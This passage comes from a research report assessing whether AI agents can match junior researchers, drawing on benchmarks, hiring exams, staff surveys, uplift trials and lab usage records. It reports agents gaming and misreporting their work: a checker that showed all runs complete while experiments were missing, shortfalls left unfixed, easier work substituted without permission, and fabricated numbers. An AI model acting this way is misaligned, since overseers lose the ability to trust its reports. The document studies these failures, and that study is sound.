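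Each agent received the original paper with its code and data. It had internet access and no time limit, and for the more demanding projects it had eight H200 chips, a more powerful successor to the H100. When an agent stopped, the evaluators restarted it up to five times so it could check and improve its work. Nine agents tried all 15 directions, producing 135 submissions that took an average of about 14 hours each.

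A submission is valid if it meets three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the agent did the work it describes, and the paper agrees with the code and the records of the experiments.
- **Completeness:** the agent handed over every file and record that the task required.
- **Sufficiency:** the research meets the scientist's conditions for success.

Under strict grading, a submission meets a condition only if it passes every item in that part of the rubric. This standard is very hard to meet when the rubric is long. An agent with an independent 97% chance of passing each of 40 items would pass all 40 only 30% of the time (0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30). Lee and colleagues therefore also report how many submissions pass at least 90% of the items, which this hypothetical agent would do about 99% of the time.

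None of the 135 submissions was valid. The table gives the number out of 15 that met each condition for the five agents with any successes:

| Agent | Integrity, all items | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

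The zero makes the agents look more uniformly bad than they were. Of the submissions, 134 failed the strict completeness condition, often because they lacked records such as a dated plan written before the experiments or a log for every training run. Those records matter when nobody watched the work, but a supervisor could ask for a missing log and get it quickly. The scientific failures were more serious. The judge found that 83 submissions missed the scientist's targets and that 104 explained or analyzed their results inadequately. Even with a tenth of the items forgiven, the best agent did what the scientist had asked in only four of 15 projects.

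### False claims in agents' papers

The integrity check failed 114 submissions. In 90 of them the paper did not match the code or the agreed procedure, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper described work that the agent had not done. Many papers had more than one of these faults. Only two submissions invented data outright, presenting numbers typed into the code as if the program had computed them.

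An AI agent can make false claims without trying to deceive. Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two sizes each, but the program that launched its experiments included each kind at only one size. Fable 5 then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the checker showed 41 of 41 runs complete when four planned experiments were missing. The agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews.

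Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found this kind of overly lenient checking in 58. In 34, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall without trying to fix it. In 21, it replaced the assigned work with something smaller or easier without permission. An agent's longer runs scored no better than its shorter ones.

Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers, yet the shadow evaluations found no sign that the model had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Part of the difference probably comes from the standard, because Lee and colleagues count any claim that a reader can't verify as a failure. The scaffold may explain some of the rest. In the shadow evaluations, the main agent had instructions to double-check the work it delegated to helpers, and it caught all five cases in which a helper made up or misreported a result.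 If so, developers can prevent many false claims by changing the scaffold.

### How far to trust the automated judge

GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times against standards that scientists had written and corrected. An item counted as passed if Astra passed it at least three times. Lee and colleagues chose Astra because it graded more consistently than Opus 5.5. In a trial on 52 submissions, Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of them, compared with 57.7% for Opus 5.5.

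A consistent judge can still be wrong, so the scientists also read some of the papers without knowing which agent had written them. Lee and colleagues split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms and compared these with the judge's verdicts:

| What the scientists commented on | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
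| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy, because the comparison uses only criticisms and a judge that failed every paper would agree with all of them. In the last row, the judge caught 0.75 × 0.64 = 48% of what the scientists disliked about a paper's quality and impact. One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier research without showing how it had led to the new method. The judge had rated the same passages as substantial because they included all the comparisons with earlier methods.

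Astra was also the highest-scoring agent, but the scientists checked only papers by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so nobody has compared Astra's grades for its own papers with an expert's. Bias in its own favor could explain some of Astra's lead on integrity, but not the main result, since Astra failed all of its own papers too. It is harder to rule out that the grading was too strict, because these directions are new and there are no human-written follow-ups to show whether good work by a person would pass every item.

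### Tests of research judgment alone

When a whole project fails, it is hard to tell which decision went wrong, so some evaluators test judgment separately. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in the November 2026 update that reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's own researchers, who design such evaluations professionally, graded the designs. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a set of rated conceptual arguments, probably the same set, to test Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September.

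The evaluation-design task also provides some evidence of progress. METR described the work of newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar". The staff found none of the designs useful, so the bar is presumably a competent attempt rather than a design METR would adopt. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A growth rate like the one for time horizons can't be calculated from two verbal grades.

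Choosing between research proposals is easier to score if experts agree on which is better, but they often don't. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 on a five-point scale. At first, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others disagreed because somebody had misread the proposal. After the researchers discussed their ratings in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only strong preferences. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. For these, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

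Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The margin of error is about ten points, so even Fable 5's result could be luck, and the test can't rank the models. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is more likely to be real, though its true size could be much smaller or larger.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. That bias may be fairly easy to correct, and they think future models could close the gap.

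A larger test has to rely on noisier answers. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR and used the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. Ten times as many examples make the margin of error much smaller, but the labels depend on the same reviewing process that makes acceptances hard to interpret.

### Judgment, scaffold or the graders' bar

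Scaffolds probably explain some of the failures. Restarting an agent stops it from finishing early, and a second agent that checks the first can catch false claims. But the main faults appeared in OpenClaw, Codex and the developers' own scaffolds that Lee and colleagues used for most of their agents. The shadow evaluation team also asked Fable 5 to improve OpenClaw's instructions after the early trials. Its sweeping changes, based on a single run, didn't solve the problem. A much better scaffold may still exist, but these researchers tried hard to find one.

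Every overall result was a failure because the graders set a high standard. NeurIPS papers and publishable follow-ups in physics are well above what an intern has to produce under OpenAI's definition, and a good intern would usually fail by the same standards. But even in a two-page report, a supervisor would object to mistakes such as drawing a general conclusion from six failed attempts or reporting experiments that never ran.

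That leaves judgment, which covers several skills in these experiments. The agents' first ideas were good. They could also recognize many of their own faults when they reviewed a draft, although the internal reviewer rejected everything it saw, so nobody knows whether it would have recognized a good paper. But they could not decide which criticism mattered most and change the project because of it. In *Into the Unknown*, the scientist had already chosen the direction and written down the conditions for success, and the agents still stopped before meeting them. This is stronger evidence against the intern label than the shadow evaluations are, because an intern's job is to carry out somebody else's direction, even if these directions would take a person far longer than a few days.

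The same benchmark provides the clearest evidence of improvement. Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, met 60% of the scientists' direction-specific items and 65% of the integrity items. Opus 5.5, released a few months later, met 80% and 90%. The judge was a competitor's model, so it should not have been biased toward either one. At this rate, agents could soon produce some submissions that are valid even under strict grading.

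Neither study tested the arrangement in OpenAI's definition, in which a person directs the work. In the detector project, a supervisor checking in after fourteen hours could have told the agent in two sentences to use real data and try another approach. If the paper had then improved greatly, the agent would have been a useful intern with poor judgment. No one gave a junior researcher the same question, six days and $3,000, and asked the same authors to grade the result.

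## Direct comparisons with people: hiring tests, staff surveys and a randomized trial

Evaluators rarely try their tasks on junior researchers. Most human baselines come from experienced professionals, published authors or whole company teams, so an agent that loses to them may still be better than an intern. Even if an agent beats them on a 12-hour task, it may be worse than an intern at most of an intern's work.

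A few comparisons are more direct. Anthropic has tested its models on an exam for job applicants and asked its staff whether a model could replace an entry-level colleague. METR has run a pilot trial of how much a newer model speeds up a person's research.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

An evaluator who asks a summer intern and an agent to speed up the same training script can give them equal equipment more easily than equal time. In RE-Bench, for example, people and agents start from the same solution, with the same chips and the same way to check their score. But an agent reads code much faster than a person. Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* reports that people typically spend half of a two-hour hiring exam at Anthropic reading and understanding the problem. A two-hour limit therefore gives a person about one hour to improve the program and an agent almost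 two.

The evaluator could hold spending equal instead. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent make the same improvement. For example, $500 might buy a 20% speed-up from the agent and 5% from an intern, but the agent then runs out of ideas and the intern catches up at $4,000. The agent's expenditure horizon would be $4,000, and the agent would be the better choice for any smaller budget. An intern costs less per hour than a senior engineer but needs more hours, so it isn't obvious which of them would give the agent the longer horizon.

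The evaluator also has to decide whether the intern may use AI. Few real interns work without it, but a test that allows it measures whether a person adds anything to an agent rather than whether the agent is as good as the person.

Background knowledge is harder still to equalize. As METR's contractors showed, newcomers to a codebase are much slower than the people who maintain it. An intern also starts as a newcomer, but colleagues explain the code and mention which ideas failed last year. Much of this was never written down, so an agent given all the intern's documents would still lack it. The intern also gets regular feedback, whereas most agents in published tests work alone. To equalize feedback, the same supervisor could comment on the intern's and the agent's reports without knowing which were the agent's.

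Even then, an eight-hour task would miss most of what happens in an internship. Three months is about 480 working hours, or 60 such tasks. An intern may spend the first day installing software, and the company mainly wants the work of the later weeks. If a supervisor mentions in the second week that a dataset has faulty labels, a competent intern will still remember it in the tenth. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a project, so an agent can use the comment only if its scaffold stored it and retrieves it at the right moment. To measure this kind of learning, an evaluator could give interns and agents a series of related tasks in one codebase and compare their performance on the last task with that on the first. This would take a whole summer, and the models would be out of date by the end.

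### Anthropic's exam for performance engineers

Anthropic's take-home exam meets some of these conditions. Tristan Hume, a lead on the team that makes Anthropic's models run faster on its chips, designed it to select new engineers, so candidates have a good reason to try hard. More than 1,000 have completed it since early 2024, working at home with their own tools, and they are allowed to use AI. Some are as junior as anyone in these comparisons, since several of the team's best engineers joined straight from undergraduate study.

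Candidates get a simulated chip and a program that follows many paths through a branching tree, one step at a time. The chip can do many operations in each clock cycle, so candidates rewrite the program to do more at once. The score is the number of cycles the program takes, and lower is better. The original time limit was four hours.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole exam to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human result within the time limit. Hume found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version of the exam from that point. He also cut the time limit to two hours, because long exams were delaying the hiring process.

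The second version stayed in use for several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory couldn't supply data any faster. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the problem, and within two hours it had matched the best human result. The candidate who achieved that result had used Claude 4 heavily.

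Hume's hint resembles ordinary supervision of junior staff. One sentence from somebody who knew a better answer existed got the agent past the point where it had given up. Other candidates didn't get this help. But Hume then ran the model in a scaffold that let it use more computing power, and it beat the best human result in two hours.

| Attempt | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in the scaffold | 2,164 |
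| Claude Opus 4.5, informal session, about level with the best person in two hours | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the scaffold | 1,579 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the scaffold | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved scaffold | 1,363 |

With unlimited time, the best person still did substantially better than any Claude model had. This may be because people keep finding new ideas for longer, at least on this problem. In the table, extending Opus 4.5's time from two hours to 11.5 reduced its cycle count by only 6%, while a better scaffold then reduced it by another 8%.

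Hume's next attempt at a harder exam used a problem from his own work, moving data around on a chip without different parts of the program interfering with each other. Opus 4.5 found an approach he hadn't thought of. He changed the problem to rule out that approach, but the model solved the new version once it had a larger reasoning budget. Engineers have struggled with this problem on many kinds of chip, so the model had probably seen many similar solutions in training.

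Hume then stopped trying to make the exam realistic. It now consists of puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language, which candidates have to solve with as few instructions as possible. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle he tested it on, and colleagues who knew the problem less well than he did could outperform it. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, so people may no longer have this advantage.

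Passing an exam like this is weaker evidence that a model can do the job than that a person can. The first candidate to get an outstanding score soon started work on Anthropic's chips and found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. The exam had not tested that skill directly, but it predicted success because people who can optimize an unfamiliar program in four hours usually have other skills that the job requires. Nobody has established that the same is true of models, and the team's experience suggests that it isn't. After Opus 4.5 matched its best applicants, Anthropic still wanted more performance engineers. Hume describes their work as difficult debugging, systems design, checking correctness and simplifying Claude's code.

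Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, made a more direct comparison with a job by testing six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two models in the title, which lead its general index of AI capabilities. That standard may be higher than one for interns. Even so, a year after a model matched the best applicants on a two-hour exam, much stronger models were still failing at ordinary work for a research organization.

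### Asking staff whether a model could replace a junior colleague

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on abilities and risks, with each major model. The cards have included a staff survey since at least the one for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The surveys became important because the company's automatic tests stopped being informative. Anthropic had designed these as "rule-out" tests. A model that failed tasks any entry-level researcher should manage couldn't replace one, but passing didn't show that it could.

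By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was passing most of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability. It scored 0.61 on a set of smaller versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Anthropic would have ruled out entry-level ability if the score had been below 0.60. In April, Claude Mythos Preview passed two of the three tests for which Anthropic had estimated what a person could achieve in 40 hours. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's judgment of Opus 4.6 was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

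The surveys give these counts:

| Model | Respondents | Could replace a junior researcher now | Could do so with about three months' work on scaffolds and similar tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 | 3 more said "likely" |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 | 4 gave it a 50% chance |

The numbers don't form a trend, because Anthropic changed both the question and the people it asked. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a few technical staff spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, then said whether it could "completely automate" a junior machine learning researcher. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (an "L4") in the respondent's own field. Someone in an easily automated field could answer yes without thinking the model could replace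 junior staff in general.

The samples are also so small that they could miss a sizable minority. If a third of Anthropic's researchers had believed that Sonnet 4.5 could do a junior colleague's job, there would still have been a 6% chance, or (2/3)⁷, that none of seven chosen at random would say so. The actual respondents weren't chosen at random. Earlier surveys concentrated on "superusers", the people who get the most out of the models, while the Opus 4.6 survey drew respondents from most or all of Anthropic's technical fields. Anthropic noted that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but that people who seldom use a model can't judge it well.

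A larger problem is that the follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey could only lower the number of yeses. Five of the 16 respondents thought that replacement was possible already or likely within three months, though some of them had given conflicting answers elsewhere, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection, so the number of clear yeses fell to zero. That may well be the right number, but Anthropic didn't follow up with the 11 who had said no, some of whom could have misread the question too. It did no such follow-up for Mythos Preview, though it suspected that one would have reduced the numbers again.

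The survey result for Claude Opus 4.5 counted as reassuring because most respondents thought the model couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most put their own speed-up below three times. By that standard, the result would still have been reassuring if a quarter of them had thought the model could replace a junior colleague.

The written comments are more useful than the counts. Several people thought that Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for entry-level work. It sometimes finished a junior researcher's week-long task in less than a day, with some help. But it missed consequences that no test checked, and it had trouble revising a plan when new information came in. Respondents criticized Mythos Preview's taste and how it handled ambiguous week-long tasks, checked its own work and understood the organization's priorities. In Anthropic's usage records, Opus 4.6 failed a significant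 number of real tasks that entry-level researchers would have found straightforward.

In one example from the card for Mythos Preview, the model wrote a tutorial on chip optimization in which the user found four errors, some of them after asking for a fact-check. During the same session, the model mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished. In another example, it gave two confident and contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own interface works. It made a test call only when the user asked for one, and that single call showed that the second explanation was wrong. Anthropic picked these examples because they were representative and easy to share, so they don't show how often such errors happen. They do show how a model can pass a 40-hour test and still not replace an intern, since a good intern would make some of these mistakes in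 the first week but probably wouldn't keep making them.

A developer's employees are in some ways the best people to ask, because they know the job, use the newest models before anyone else and see the failures. However, they have a stake in the answer. Many own part of the company and have reason to admire its product, while answering yes could have obliged their employer to take costly precautions. They also instruct and correct the model all day, so they may find it hard to imagine how it would perform without their help. An anonymous survey by an outside body, with a random sample and the same wording for each model, would remove some of these problems at little cost.

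By September 2026 Anthropic was describing its models in broader terms, comparing them with its research staff as a whole. Its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 put the model well below its human researchers and engineers, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 called that model "far from substituting" for them. Both statements could be true even if a model were able to replace the most junior staff.

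Outsiders have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusions about its higher threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected to the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold. He calls such decisions "a function of vibes" because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes an overall judgment.

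### Uplift and autonomous ability

In the same surveys, people report how much faster they work with the model. The gain in speed or quality from using a model is called uplift, and it differs from the model's ability to do a task alone.

Take a task that needs eight hours of a researcher's time. Suppose an agent completes it half the time, and the researcher spends one hour writing instructions and two checking the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task personally. On average this takes

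1 + 2 + (0.5 × 8) = 7 hours

so the uplift is only 8 / 7, or 1.14. If a program can do the checking, the average falls to five hours and the uplift rises to 1.6. Now take a weaker model that never completes the task but writes drafts that save the researcher three hours. Its uplift is also 8 / 5, or 1.6, with a success rate of zero. A high uplift therefore doesn't show that a model could replace anybody, and a model that often succeeds alone may save little time if its work is hard to check.

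Uplift can mean several things, because people change what they do once they have AI. METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people would have done without AI, uplift on the tasks they choose once they have it, and uplift in the value of their work. For example, a researcher might spend four hours a day coding and four reading before AI makes their coding four times as fast. The same work then takes 1 + 4 = 5 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.6. If the researcher now chooses to code for five hours and read for three, that day's work would have taken 20 + 3 = 23 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 2.9. The increase in value is probably somewhere in between, because the researcher prefers the new day to the old one but would not have thought the extra code worth 15 more hours of work.

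People who report that AI makes them three times as fast may be thinking of any of these. METR (2026) therefore now asks separately about speed and about value, meaning what the respondent's team or managers would find valuable. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa estimates that coding agents at least double a researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree.

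The survey for Opus 4.6 shows how unstable self-reports can be. Respondents estimated that their own productivity had risen by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If all 16 gave an estimate, removing the highest would lower the mean to about 115%. In the previous survey, of power users of Claude Opus 4.5, the median was the same, a doubling of speed, but the mean was over three times their usual speed. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quoted Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that those figures were inflated.

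### METR's trials of uplift

A randomized trial doesn't depend on what people believe about their own speed. METR's first trial, in the first half of 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20%. The models they used are now very old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that METR decided the results were unreliable.

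The main reason was that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI. Those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to decline, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have put off others. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so nobody could tell how long they had spent on each task. Some developers told METR that they now attempted different kinds of tasks, ones that suited AI.

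METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids most of these problems. Everyone works with AI, so nobody has a reason to refuse, and each participant gets a randomly chosen model. Everyone also has the same task, so people can't choose work that suits their model. In the pilot, participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). Each had eight hours of active human time, which is a sensible limit when agents can work unattended, because human attention is then the scarce resource.

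Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that participants using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Fable 5 within months of it, so this is a large gain for a short period.

The pilot compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so its figure of 1.8 doesn't include the effect of Opus 4.6 itself. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as without AI, Fable 5 would make them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down, the total would be below 1.8.

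A speed-up in hours can also correspond to a small difference in results. Progress on optimization tasks usually slows after the easy gains, as it did on Hume's exam, where Opus 4.5 needed almost six times as long to save another 6% of the cycles. On a task like that, a model that starts out 6% ahead would appear almost six times as fast. Results may improve faster with time on a fine-tuning script, but there is still reason to be careful about applying the 1.8 to other work, partly because optimizing such a script is the kind of task at which agents do best.

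Differences between people add noise. If participants varied as much as METR's baseliners do in ErnestScribbler's analysis, each group would need about 16 people before a 1.8-fold difference between the groups' times could be distinguished from chance. METR published the result as a research note, a format for unpolished work, and presents it mainly as a test of the method.

The method could be adapted to test whether AI agents are comparable to interns. An AI company could randomly assign each of its senior researchers an intern or an agent for the summer, give both groups the same list of projects, and record how many hours of supervision each project took. Other researchers would grade the reports without knowing whether an intern or an agent had done the work.

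## Records of AI research work inside the laboratories

AI companies routinely give research work to agents, and their software records most of it. In September 2026, OpenAI used such records to support its claim that it had built an automated research intern. Two months later, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI had sped up the company as a whole.

### How usage records differ from tests

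Records of how researchers at AI companies use models in their daily work avoid the common complaint that tests are unlike real work. A researcher might ask an agent why a training run has slowed down, tell it after ten minutes that it is looking at the wrong machine, and finish the repair by hand. Sessions like this are full of vague requests, half-finished code and interruptions. Evaluators usually remove these and give every model the same task under the same conditions.

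Usage records have no control group. If researchers run twice as many experiments after they start using agents, nobody knows how many they would have run without the agents, since the company may also have bought more chips in the meantime. Success rates are hard to compare over time because the tasks change too. Researchers who come to trust an agent give it harder work, which lowers its success rate. The rate rises when researchers learn what the agent can't do and stop assigning it those tasks.

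The company is also measuring itself. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic published unaudited usage figures days after filing to go public. One figure put Claude's success rate on the hardest and least-specified coding tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. Companies can be frank about the limits of such numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that an eightfold rise in code per engineer "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". But outsiders still can't check the figures against the sessions themselves.

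In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

### OpenAI's September 2026 figures

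On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had reached its intern goal "according to our measurements". Most of the measurements it published concern how much its researchers use agents. In mid-August, agents across its research organization worked 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday, up from less than one before June.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. At OpenAI's ratio, 100 researchers who each work eight hours put in 800 hours while their agents run for 2,480. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output for each day that people work, but running time doesn't measure output. For example, the ResearchGym agent added to its running time while it kept checking on a stalled training job. A researcher who keeps four agents running for eight hours reaches four agent-workdays, whatever the agents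 produce.

The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. A customer who spent this much would presumably find the agents worth the money, but OpenAI's researchers don't pay the bill, so their usage is weaker evidence of the agents' value.

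The gap between the two figures is wide, so a minority of heavy users probably accounts for much of the 3.1. Part of the gap may come from OpenAI's broad definition of a researcher, which covers everyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter was higher in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. It adds that its computing power grew significantly over the same period, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents.

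A fall in requests for technical help at OpenAI may be better evidence than more impressive-sounding figures. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. People who could still ask a colleague were apparently getting good enough answers from an agent. Those answers require knowledge of OpenAI's own systems, which a new intern would need weeks to pick up.

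OpenAI sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of AI R&D. In January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share. This fits the work an intern would do. However, counting text exaggerates the gap between coding and planning, because a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines.

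### How a classifier judged success

OpenAI estimated how often the agents did what people asked, since heavy use alone doesn't show this. It used an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to examine the records of other agents' sessions. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would have needed, then looked at how often the agent succeeded and how often someone had to step in. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several groups. In the latest six months, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

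OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Suppose an agent clearly succeeds at 40 out of 100 tasks and fails at 30, and the other 30 are uncertain. The reported success rate would be 40 / 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. The uncertain cases are unlikely to be a random sample, because some results are harder to check than others. Running a repaired script shows whether it works, but confirming an explanation of why a model loses track of long documents may take weeks. The exclusion therefore biases the figures towards tasks that are easy to verify, as happens with benchmarks.

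The chart of success rates over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This sensibly limits noise, but it is most likely to exclude rare kinds of work, which probably include requests that would take a person several days.

The time estimates are another weak point. METR's researchers could usually estimate a task's length only to within a factor of four. Each of OpenAI's bands covers a factor of two, so if the classifier is about as accurate, many tasks are in the wrong band. A classifier can also count a job as finished because the agent confidently reported that it was, and human reviewers of AI-written papers have made the same mistake.

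### The November update

OpenAI published new figures on November 18 under the subtitle "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention at all:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

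In October, agents did better alone on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could handle unaided had more than doubled in seven months. METR found that the time horizon on its own tasks doubled every 3.6 months, a rate that would have produced nearly fourfold growth over the same period.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes clear that these are percentages of the tasks researchers chose to delegate, so they don't mean that agents could do 46% of OpenAI's research.

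Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. An intern can monitor a training run, and much of the time may be spent waiting. Inference code is closer to the work of Anthropic's performance engineers. The 25% figure comes from a different company and different models, but it is consistent with Hume's account of why Anthropic kept hiring such engineers after a model had matched the best applicants on their hiring exam.

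With differences this large, the average can rise even if the agents don't improve. Imagine that researchers delegate only these two kinds of work. If monitoring makes up 10% of the requests, the average success rate is

0.1 × 79 + 0.9 × 25 = 30%

and if it makes up 40%, the average is 47%. Monitoring was one of the categories that OpenAI saw grow most noticeably between January and August, so part of the rise from 23% to 46% may have come from a change in what people asked for. A breakdown of each kind of work over time would settle how much.

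### Whether the figures meet OpenAI's definition

The usage records support one part of the definition well, that the system can do well-defined tasks under human direction. Agents complete a large share of the checkable work that researchers give them, and researchers keep giving them more. The interventions don't count against the label either, because speaking to an intern once or twice during a day's work is normal supervision.

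The evidence is much thinner on length. The longest tasks in these figures would take a person four to eight hours, which is at most one working day. The definition also includes tasks of "a few days", or perhaps 24 working hours. METR's logistic curve gives a rough idea of what would happen at that length. If the two October figures apply to tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middles of their bands on a doubling scale, the curve through them has a slope of 0.46 and reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours. For a 24-hour task it gives

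1 / (1 + exp(0.46 × log₂(24 / 2.2))) = 17%

So an agent might finish about one three-day task in six without help. This estimate is weak because it extrapolates from two data points to tasks four times as long as the midpoint of the longest band. Human direction would raise the success rate, perhaps by a lot. One in six would arguably meet a definition that says only that the system "can" do such tasks, but it would be too low for a supervisor who needed the work by a deadline.

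The same curve seems to conflict with METR's time horizons, which reach 27 hours for the best public models. Some of the difference comes from METR's use of clean, self-contained tasks, and some may come from the two organizations counting different people's time. METR times newcomers, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to repair code as the people who maintain it. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time of somebody who already knows the code, a task that takes that person 2.2 hours would take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours, a range that includes METR's 27. An intern is also a newcomer, so OpenAI's agents may well be doing tasks that would take an intern a few days, but OpenAI's definition refers to a skilled researcher.

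OpenAI's published evidence supports the claim well for supervised work of up to a day. For anything longer, the claim is plausible but not demonstrated, though OpenAI may have unpublished measurements of longer tasks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

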